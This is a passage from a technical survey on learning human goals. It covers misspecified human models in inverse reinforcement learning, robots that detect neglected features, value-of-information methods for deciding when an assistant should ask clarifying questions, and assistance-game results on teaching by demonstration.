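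Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede part of this: they give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

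The hopeful result therefore applies better to a system that has to infer a few well-chosen numbers, and the pessimistic result to one that can assign any reward to any transition. Designers can move towards the first case by shortening the list of things a person might care about, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out something the person does care about.

### Actions, information and plans

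In a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans write that in practice a system can easily misunderstand the actions open to a person, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

Mistakes about actions include the wrong option sets discussed earlier, but even recognising an action can be hard. Suppose a system learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind, which the video doesn't show. Software that labels the blow as an ordinary action assumes, without that information, that it does reveal something about those values.

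Systems often assume that people know more than they do. The walker in the last section, for example, didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A system with no model of forgetting might conclude from someone's keystrokes that they like resetting passwords.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because a badly wrong model of a person can predict their behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in it may bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong model then predicts better. The correct explanation might still predict the details better,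 since the way people study or train reveals what they are aiming at. Steinhardt and Evans call this argument reasonable but point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences had for years predicted better than models based on grammar.

The available data make this problem worse. Most records cover many people briefly, so they don't show how one person's plan unfolds. Internet companies follow individuals for years, but only online. They may record that a student read the course notes every day, but not the exam or the internship that the reading was for.

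Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a confident error of the kind Berk's theorem describes. Alice has nine days to write a paper that she cares about, but she puts it off until the last day. One observer assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and infers how much noise there is and how much she values the paper. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. A second observer, which allows for hyperbolic discounting of the future, never becomes confident that the paper is worth less than the effort.

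When Alice finally writes the paper, the first observer's estimate jumps back to about where it started. A rational person would have written the paper on the first day or not at all, so the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise.

### Goals outside the hypothesis space

If a model suddenly has to assume more noise to explain a person's behavior, that can be a warning that the model is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this warning to detect when a person cares about something the robot cannot represent. The robot scores each movement by a few features, such as its distance from a laptop, and tries to infer how much weight the person gives to each. It infers the noise parameter $\beta$ together with these weights from each demonstration, rather than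 fixing $\beta$ in advance.

If some set of weights explains the movement well, the posterior favours those weights and a high $\beta$. If the movement looks inefficient under every set of weights, the posterior favours a low $\beta$ for all of them, and Bobu and colleagues take this as a sign that the features can't explain the movement. They require every weight vector to have the same magnitude, since $\beta$ would otherwise depend on the scale of the weights.

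When $\beta$ is low, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input. If it does neither, it still learns little, because at $\beta = 0$ every set of weights predicts the same random behaviour, so the belief about the weights stays at the prior.

In the first tests, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the right weights. When they kept it away from their bodies, a distance the model had no feature for, the probability stayed spread over all weights, with a low $\beta$.

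Two other tests show how the signal can mislead. From a different starting position, some movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that these participants cared about the laptop. A high $\beta$ shows only that some feature the robot knows about fits the movements, perhaps because it is correlated with the one the person cares about.

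A low $\beta$ can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so an immediate drop scored best and the gradual movements scored poorly. A single demonstration left the robot's estimate uncertain, although all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right weights.

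Physical corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push $u$ with the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much the person dislikes effort. A push 10% stronger than necessary gives a $\hat\beta$ 38 times as high as one three times as strong as necessary. Someone who twists the arm to level the cup may lower it slightly by accident, but this would be a very inefficient way to lower it. From labelled examples, the robot learns how likely each $\hat\beta$ is for corrections that it can and can't explain. It then scales each update of the weights by the probability that it can explain the correction.

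Twelve people tried this method and one with a fixed $\beta$, without knowing which was which. In two tasks they corrected a feature that was in the robot's model, and in two they corrected one that was missing from it. When the feature was missing, the robot ended significantly closer to the desired movement with this method, and participants reported less unwanted learning. When the feature was in the model, the methods didn't differ significantly. Participants didn't rate the robot as understanding the task any better with this method, which makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning something false but can't supply the missing feature.

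The more features a robot's model has, the harder it is for the robot to detect that one is missing. Some combination of the existing features is more likely to explain any single input, and the robot then treats the effect of the missing feature as a little noise. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a robot would need many varied inputs before it became clear that no single set of weights could explain them all.

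### Features the teacher neglected

A robot can also go wrong about a feature that it does know. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. A standard method concludes that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, trace this mistake to the use of one $\beta$ for the whole task, and give each feature $\phi_i$ of a demonstration $\xi$ its own:

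$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product of the two affects behaviour, so the demonstrations are the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but wasn't paying attention to it.

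The robot can still work out which features the teacher may have neglected, because these vary more from one demonstration to the next than features the teacher controls carefully. To find out how much variation to expect, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible subset of the features, and recorded the variance of each feature with and without attention. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of neglected features, given the variances in the real demonstrations. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

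The robot names the flagged features and asks for new demonstrations that account for them, an approach discussed in the next section. When it learns from the combined data, it gives the flagged features a low $\beta_i$ in the original demonstrations and a high $\beta_i$ in the new ones.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table while the system tracked a laptop, the table, a bystander and the tilt of the cup. The system received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more aimed at the features it had flagged. When one feature was neglected, the method recovered the true reward better than requesting demonstrations about random features did, and nearly as well as a version that was told which feature was neglected. It gained least when the neglected feature was the distance to the table, because movements that did well on the other three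 features often stayed near the table anyway. Adding four irrelevant objects, such as a fork and an apple, didn't remove the advantage.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test movements. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

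Most of this difference came from how the system used the demonstrations. Without the separate values of $\beta_i$, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the behaviour worse, by 0.017. With separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did affect what people paid attention to, and it justified the higher $\beta_i$ because people were probably attending to that feature.

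The study didn't test detection, because the robot always named the right feature. In the simulations that did test it, the demonstrators either attended closely to a feature or ignored it completely, like the demonstrators Merker and colleagues had used to set the expected variances. Real attention comes in degrees and may shift during a movement. The method also treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated. And if a feature hardly varied in the training environment, its variance can't be used to tell whether the teacher was attending to it.

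## Choosing which question to ask

In the coffee-cup study, the robot named a neglected feature and requested more demonstrations of it. It could also have asked people to compare two movements, or asked nothing and relied on the information it already had. Every question takes someone's time, so a system needs a way to work out which question would help most and whether it is worth asking.

### Two ways to score a question

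The information gain of a question is the expected fall in uncertainty about the goal. Let $b(r)$ be the probability that the system currently gives to reward function $r$. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(b) = -\sum_r b(r) \log_2 b(r)$$

which is 0 if the system is certain and 1 bit if two goals are equally likely. If answer $y$ to question $q$ would change the belief from $b$ to $b_y$, the information gain is

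$$IG(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(b_y)$$

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 as a way to choose experiments.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. If $U(a,r)$ is how good action $a$ is for a person with reward function $r$, then

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_a \sum_r b_y(r)\, U(a,r) \;-\; \max_a \sum_r b(r)\, U(a,r)$$

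A question's value of information is the average value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now. For the system at the fork, asking which goal was right has a value of information of 0.16. The concept comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a rule for language-model agents. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive.

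Suppose an assistant gives one goal a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The right action earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 20. Asking a question loses 1 point, and the user answers it truthfully. Acting on the more likely goal has an expected score of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, and asking first has a score of $10 - 1 = 9$, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong action afterwards, so that the assistant loses 1 point for the correction but earns 10 instead of losing 20. Acting without asking then has an expected score of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 = 9.7$, so the assistant should act.

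| | Mistakes are final | The user can correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting now | 1 | 9.7 |
| Value of asking first, minus the cost of the question | 9 | 9 |
| Value of information | 9 | 0.3 |
| Information gain | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

If mistakes are final, the assistant should ask about the user's goal unless it is at least 96.7% sure of it. If the user can correct mistakes, the assistant should never ask, because a correction is no more trouble than a question and may turn out to be unnecessary. The answer would remove all uncertainty about the goal in both cases, so the information gain is the same. A rule that asks whenever the gain exceeds some number of bits must therefore be wrong in one of them.

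Information gain can also favour a question whose answer won't affect the agent's decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the user's deadline can affect the choice, but asking which airline they prefer can't, even if the answer reveals a lot about them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is the value of information for a system whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. Information gain therefore suits a system that only has to form accurate beliefs, or one that will use the inferred rewards for many future decisions that can't be listed yet. It is also easier to calculate, because it doesn't require knowing what each action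 is worth. Several recent methods for language models use it. *CLAIM* (2026) generates several clarifying questions, simulates an answer to each, and picks the question after which the models' own answers vary least in meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a 3.7% higher average success rate with 0.3 extra steps per task.

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information rule on tasks with different stakes. Naming the right animal in one game earned 1 point, while naming the right disease in another earned 10. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence needs a new threshold whenever the stakes or the penalty for asking a question change. Across the tasks and penalties tested, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without tuning.

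### Early active reward learning

Early research on choosing questions for robots to ask focused on reducing uncertainty, and later work gradually took the consequences into account. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built a system that generates pairs of driving trajectories and asks people which they prefer. It picks the pair whose answer should remove the largest volume from the space of possible reward weights. In a simulated driving task, it learned faster than systems that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate the trajectories.

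Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under this criterion, because the score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. The method worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on a more useful question before finding this one. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

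Information gain avoids this problem, as another way of writing it shows:

$$IG(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(y \mid q, r)\right]$$

A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. Suppose two equally likely reward functions favour opposite options, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. If the options differ in reward by 0.2, the person's answer is almost random and provides 0.007 bits of information about which reward function is theirs. If the options differ by 4, the answer provides 0.87 bits. Users in the study by Bıyık and colleagues found these questions easier, and the robot learned faster. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found that robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, both in simulations and with real users.

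Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions based on how badly the robot might perform, which none of the criteria above measures. They apply the loss bounds from the work on hospital robots. They sample many reward functions from the posterior and, for each state, calculate the loss from following the current best policy under each reward function. The robot asks what to do in the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, and stops asking when that percentile is low enough in every state.

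In one grid, the robot doesn't know how bad the blue cells are, but every route from the right-hand side crosses one. If the robot chooses questions based on its uncertainty about the best action, it keeps asking about that side. With the risk-aware method, it asks one question there and then asks about a yellow cell it could avoid. When the robot showed whole trajectories for the person to criticise, it learned more per question with an information-gain method, but choosing each question took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

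### Comparisons that target neglected features

Asking for new demonstrations of a neglected feature means asking someone to repeat a task they have already struggled with. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask for comparisons instead. If the robot starts from the posterior from the demonstrations, it uses its first few questions to correct wrong conclusions, because that posterior is misleading about the neglected features.

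Merker and colleagues therefore repair the belief before the first question. They approximate the posterior over the weights by a Gaussian and edit it in three blocks, using the diagnosis from their earlier study:

| Features | Mean of the new prior | Spread of the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| carefully taught | as learned from the demonstrations | as learned from the demonstrations |
| neglected | zero | flat, within a limit on the overall size of the weights |
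| irrelevant to the task | zero | narrow, and narrower the more confident a language model is that the feature is irrelevant |

The robot then chooses comparisons by standard information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the best questions are about them. The robot would learn little from comparing two movements that differ only in their distance from the laptop, because it can already predict the answer.

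With each comparison, the robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that. The explanation changes the likelihood. As in the earlier study, each feature has its own $\beta_i$, the attention the person pays to it. The robot assumes equal attention to every feature when it gives no explanation, but when it gives one, it sets $\beta_i$ to zero for all features except the neglected ones it asked about, so the answer changes its belief only about those.

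Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a cup past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two features in ten demonstrations. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method reached a 13.0% higher reward than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the combination where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them.

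Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller gain, and the Gaussian approximation on its own did worse than the standard method. Much of the improvement therefore comes from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features. The method's main weakness is that if the diagnosis wrongly flags a feature the teacher did attend to, the robot discards correct information and starts from a worse position.

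In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the learned behaviour at first, but it then got worse. The answers showed that the neglected feature mattered but not how to balance it against the others. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, a growing weight on the neglected feature shrank the rest. Adding explanations to the standard method made the final result worse in every setting.

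With real people, however, the explanations helped. Twelve participants answered comparisons about the coffee cup, ten for each neglected feature, with the old and the new prior, each with and without explanations. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason the results differed from the simulation is that the simulated person weighed every feature equally even without an explanation, which real people probably can't do.

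Participants found the comparisons easier and less tiring with an explanation, but they didn't rank those conditions significantly higher. Some disliked having to concentrate on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The study's setup also favoured the method. The researchers told participants which objectives to pursue, so nobody had to work out their own preferences, and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

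A robot that shares a task with someone can sometimes learn their goal without asking. Making pancakes and making muffins both start with mixing batter, so the early steps don't show which one a cook is making. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot choose actions that soon bring the person to a point where different goals call for different next steps. The robot weighs the information it expects to gain against progress on the task. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, this approach inferred the goal earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. It needs a list of the possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one, and it assumes that the person's goal doesn't change during the task.

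### Deciding whether to ask

A robot that compares trajectories can work with a few numerical weights, but a language-model assistant has to handle any intention a user might express. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, therefore represents intentions as sentences. It treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which user and assistant share a reward function that only the user knows. In question answering, it works as follows:

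1. A language model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means, such as "the user is asking about the 1947 film". It scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and the scores divided by their sum serve as probabilities.
2. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it writes the answer that a user with that intention might give.
3. For every simulated answer, it updates the hypotheses, drafts a reply to the original request, and estimates how well that reply would serve each hypothesis.
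4. REVOIR asks the best question if doing so is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

The comparison in step 4 is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[V_{act}(b_y) - c(y)\right] - c(q) > V_{act}(b)$$

where $c(q)$ and $c(y)$ are the costs to the user of reading the question and writing the answer. A message is free up to a chosen number of words, after which its cost rises with its length. If the reply ends the conversation, $V_{act}$ is the expected quality of the reply minus the cost of reading it. If the user can correct the reply, $V_{act}$ also includes the expected value of trying again. REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the likeliest hypothesis. In the two-goal example this is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so REVOIR would value acting at 9.7 when the user can correct mistakes, and would act.

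The weights are a rough substitute for a posterior. Under Bayes' rule, five answers that each fit one hypothesis twice as well as another give odds of 32 to 1. In step 1, the model rescores the whole conversation each time, giving 10 to a hypothesis that fits strongly and 5 to a neutral one, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1 however many answers the user gives.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If the right train depends on both the day and the destination, learning only one may not change the assistant's choice, so REVOIR may give both questions a value of zero.

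Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested the method on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The language model GPT-4o-mini both played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The information-gain version of REVOIR had the same word limits as the other version and differs only in its criterion. ReAct is a common method in which the model writes a thought before each action.

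| Method | Score when the reply is final | Questions | Score when the user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Ask until confident | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Information-gain version | 0.526 | 2.0 | 0.560 | 3.6 |
| REVOIR | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |

With this model, REVOIR's main benefit is fewer interruptions, since ReAct scored slightly higher but interrupted about twice as often. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than ReAct. When the reply was final, the information-gain version and the method that asks until it is confident scored close to REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

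REVOIR also relied on corrections when they were available. With the most generous word limits, its total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 when the reply was final to 3.9 when the user could correct it, while the information-gain version's total rose from 9.1 to 10.2. With the tightest limits, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this trade-off well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct, it asked fewer clarifying questions, and its scores improved only a little and inconsistently. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the question.

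REVOIR's advantage did not hold for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With this model, answering immediately with some reasoning beat every method that asked questions, because the model listed the actors from all versions of the film and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. Covering every interpretation can be a good alternative to asking when the user only has to skim a list, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to choose one flight to book.

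The other benchmark, ADAPT, simulates a household robot that prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the robot satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and some versions of REVOIR had the preference profiles of other simulated people as examples. The table gives the results for people who were not among the examples or the training data:

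| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Robot that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For people whose profiles were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the fine-tuned model satisfied 44.1%. REVOIR did better with about a fifth as many questions and no training. The 56.0% better indicates how REVOIR would perform for a new user, because the 58.8% comes from tests where the person's own preferences were already in the prompt.

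REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. The versions in the table keep a separate probability for every preference. A version that weighed complete lists of preferences used the same rule for asking but satisfied only 33.0% without examples, less than ReAct. The benchmark also had no version that chose questions by information gain. The results therefore support the whole system but don't show how much of the improvement comes from calculating the value of a question.

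### When the user model is wrong

On average, information never makes a decision worse, if we ignore the time and effort of getting it. The expected reward of any fixed action is a linear function of the belief, so the expected reward of the best action is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. The possible beliefs after an answer average out to the current belief, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. This proof assumes that people answer as the user model predicts and that the system then takes the best action for its new belief. Either assumption can fail in practice.

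In the two-goal example with final mistakes, suppose the user misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. An assistant that assumes truthful answers still values asking at 9, but asking is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 - 1 = 0$, less than acting at once. An assistant with a correct model of this user would see that the question is worthless. An answer favouring the less likely goal would only make the two goals equally likely, so no answer could give the assistant a reason to change its action.

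A wrong model can also make the assistant ask too little. Acting is worth 9.7 only if the user notices and corrects every mistake. If the user catches only half of them and each of the rest still loses 20, acting is worth 5.35 and asking is better. Acting is the right choice only if the user catches at least 92% of the mistakes.

In a small check of REVOIR's simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them, given what the user had meant. They agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected. In six cases, people were satisfied with an answer that conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users may therefore correct fewer mistakes than the simulated one, which would make acting first less valuable than REVOIR's results suggest.

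Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a user who violates REVOIR's assumptions about users by answering a fifth of the questions with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." When the reply was final, REVOIR still scored higher than the other methods with both models tested. A dismissive reply only wastes a question, however. The researchers did not test confident wrong answers, which do more damage in the two-goal example, and they name evaluation with real users as a next step.

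Huang and colleagues examine the other assumption, that the system makes good use of the answer. An agent gains nothing from an answer it ignores and can do worse if it misreads one. In their tests with Qwen3-4B, a rule based on estimated value of information raised the score from 26.7 to 49.2 on a travel task but lowered it from 49.1 to 39.0 on another. They therefore measure a question's value to the actual agent. They run the agent several times with the question and several times without it, starting from the same point in a conversation and with the same hidden goal, and compare the average results.

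A small network called a controller learns to predict this difference, and the agent learns from the same runs to choose questions and use the answers. A question's value can change as the agent improves, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it during training. Their method, CLEAT, had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It needs an environment that can replay a conversation many times with the hidden goal held fixed, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a real one.

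Even with real people, it can be hard to tell whether asking has helped. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, inferred the preferences of about 900 people from 20 choices each. After each choice, some participants saw the model's inferences in plain language and could keep or delete each one. For moral dilemmas, this feedback improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, it made no significant difference, yet participants clearly preferred the profiles that included the feedback. The system did not choose its questions adaptively, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave to future work. For systems that do, the film result is a warning that users may approve of what a system has learned from their answers even when it predicts their choices no better.

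## Acting and deferring under uncertainty

REVOIR treated a conversation as an assistance game, but these games also cover actions other than talking. The person can demonstrate a task, correct the machine or switch it off, and the machine can help, wait or defer to the person.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model to address two flaws they saw in ordinary IRL. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would watch people in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that the person just does the task efficiently, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

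### One shared reward

An assistance game starts with a parameter $\theta$, drawn from a prior that both players know. The parameter determines what the person wants, and only the person sees it. At each step both players see the state $s_t$, choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and see each other's choice. They try to maximise the same quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

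The machine's reward is the person's actual reward, so the machine gains from learning about $\theta$ and the person gains from teaching the machine. The designer doesn't have to reward learning or teaching separately.

Planning for a team whose members know different things is usually extremely hard, because each member has to reason about everything the others may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see and gives each a rule in advance. The person's rule names an action for every possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner can't see part of the state, here $\theta$. As a result, the machine can act optimally knowing only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$.

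The reduced problem is still large. With three actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator must choose among $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules for the person at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person has full information to make the problem exponentially smaller without losing optimality. Their method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. In practice, though, no coordinator can program the person, so the two players have to arrive at matching policies by themselves.

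### Teaching by acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why a person might deliberately do a task badly. The person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

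Making staples is worth $92(1-\theta)$ in total, and making one of each is worth 51. A person who takes the robot into account therefore makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignores the robot does so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot across a grid, using 500 random reward functions. Some demonstrators went straight to the best area and stayed there. Others visited several good areas to teach the robot about them, and the robot later behaved significantly better than it did after the direct demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate $\beta$. With a very low $\beta$, the robot learns nothing from any path. With a very high $\beta$, it expects many different reward functions to produce the same path, so the person can't signal which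 one is right.

### The limit on what one action can reveal

In these simulations the robot interpreted the demonstrations as if nobody were teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate what such a robot can miss. Suppose that $k$ actions are optimal for the goal the person wants, and that all of them are also optimal for another goal, which has $m$ optimal actions in total. The robot gives the true goal a prior probability of $b$ and sees one of the $k$ actions. As the assumed $\beta$ grows without limit, the person chooses uniformly among the optimal actions, so the likelihoods approach $1/k$ and $1/m$. The posterior probability of the true goal approaches

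$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}$$

This is below 1 whenever $b$ is below 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling, because assuming that the person is more rational can't raise it.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack. A tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

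Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's prior probability for it is $b = 0.2$. The person puts a block beside the stack. This is the only good move for the wide shape ($k = 1$) and one of two for the tall shape ($m = 2$), so the posterior probability of the wide shape can reach at most $2b/(1+b) = 0.4/1.2$, or 0.33. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and completed the tall one. Whenever the prior is below one third, the person has no move that will get the wide shape built.

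The ceiling disappears if the robot assumes that the person is choosing a move for its effect on an ordinary IRL robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give this imagined robot some randomness, a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$. After a block beside the stack, it would then place its own block there 34% of the time. With a prior of 0.2, their formulas give the person the following expected points:

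| The person's block | If the person wants the wide shape | If the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| beside the stack | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each shape now has its own best move. A perfectly rational teacher places the block beside the stack only when the goal is the wide shape, so a robot that models this teacher becomes certain of the goal after one move and finishes the right shape.

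The result depends on how consistently the person follows such small differences. By the same formulas, the robot's belief in the wide shape exceeds one half only if the person's $\beta$ is above about 2.7. If the imagined robot made fewer mistakes, with a $\beta$ of 10, the person's $\beta$ would have to be above about 545. The threshold rises because the person's reason to signal is the chance that the imagined robot will make a helpful mistake, and at a $\beta$ of 10 that chance is almost zero.

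Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game optimally if every goal has its own signalling action and signalling loses no reward. Under those conditions, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. The paperclip example doesn't meet these conditions, because teaching loses some reward there and infinitely many values of $\theta$ share three actions. They tested the reasoning in a simulation of the block example, without human participants.

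### When the person isn't teaching

A robot that expects teaching makes a new mistake if the person is simply building. Someone who wants the tall shape and pays no attention to the robot places a block beside the stack half the time, and the robot then completes the wide shape. If people want the wide shape 20% of the time, fully rational players get the right shape this often:

| | The person teaches | The person just builds |
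|---|---|---|
| The robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| The robot expects no teaching | 80% | 80% |

Expecting a teacher is therefore worthwhile here only if more than half of people teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the order of these results holds in every game with a shared payoff. Write $B$ for a builder, who just does the task, and $R_B$ for the robot's best response to the builder. $T$ is a teacher who does at least as well with $R_B$ as the builder does, and $R_T$ is the robot's best response to the teacher. Then

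$$U(T,R_T) \ge U(T,R_B) \ge U(B,R_B) \ge U(B,R_T)$$

where $U$ is the shared payoff. The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person, and the middle one holds by the definition of the teacher. Mistaking a builder for a teacher is thus never better than mistaking a teacher for a builder.

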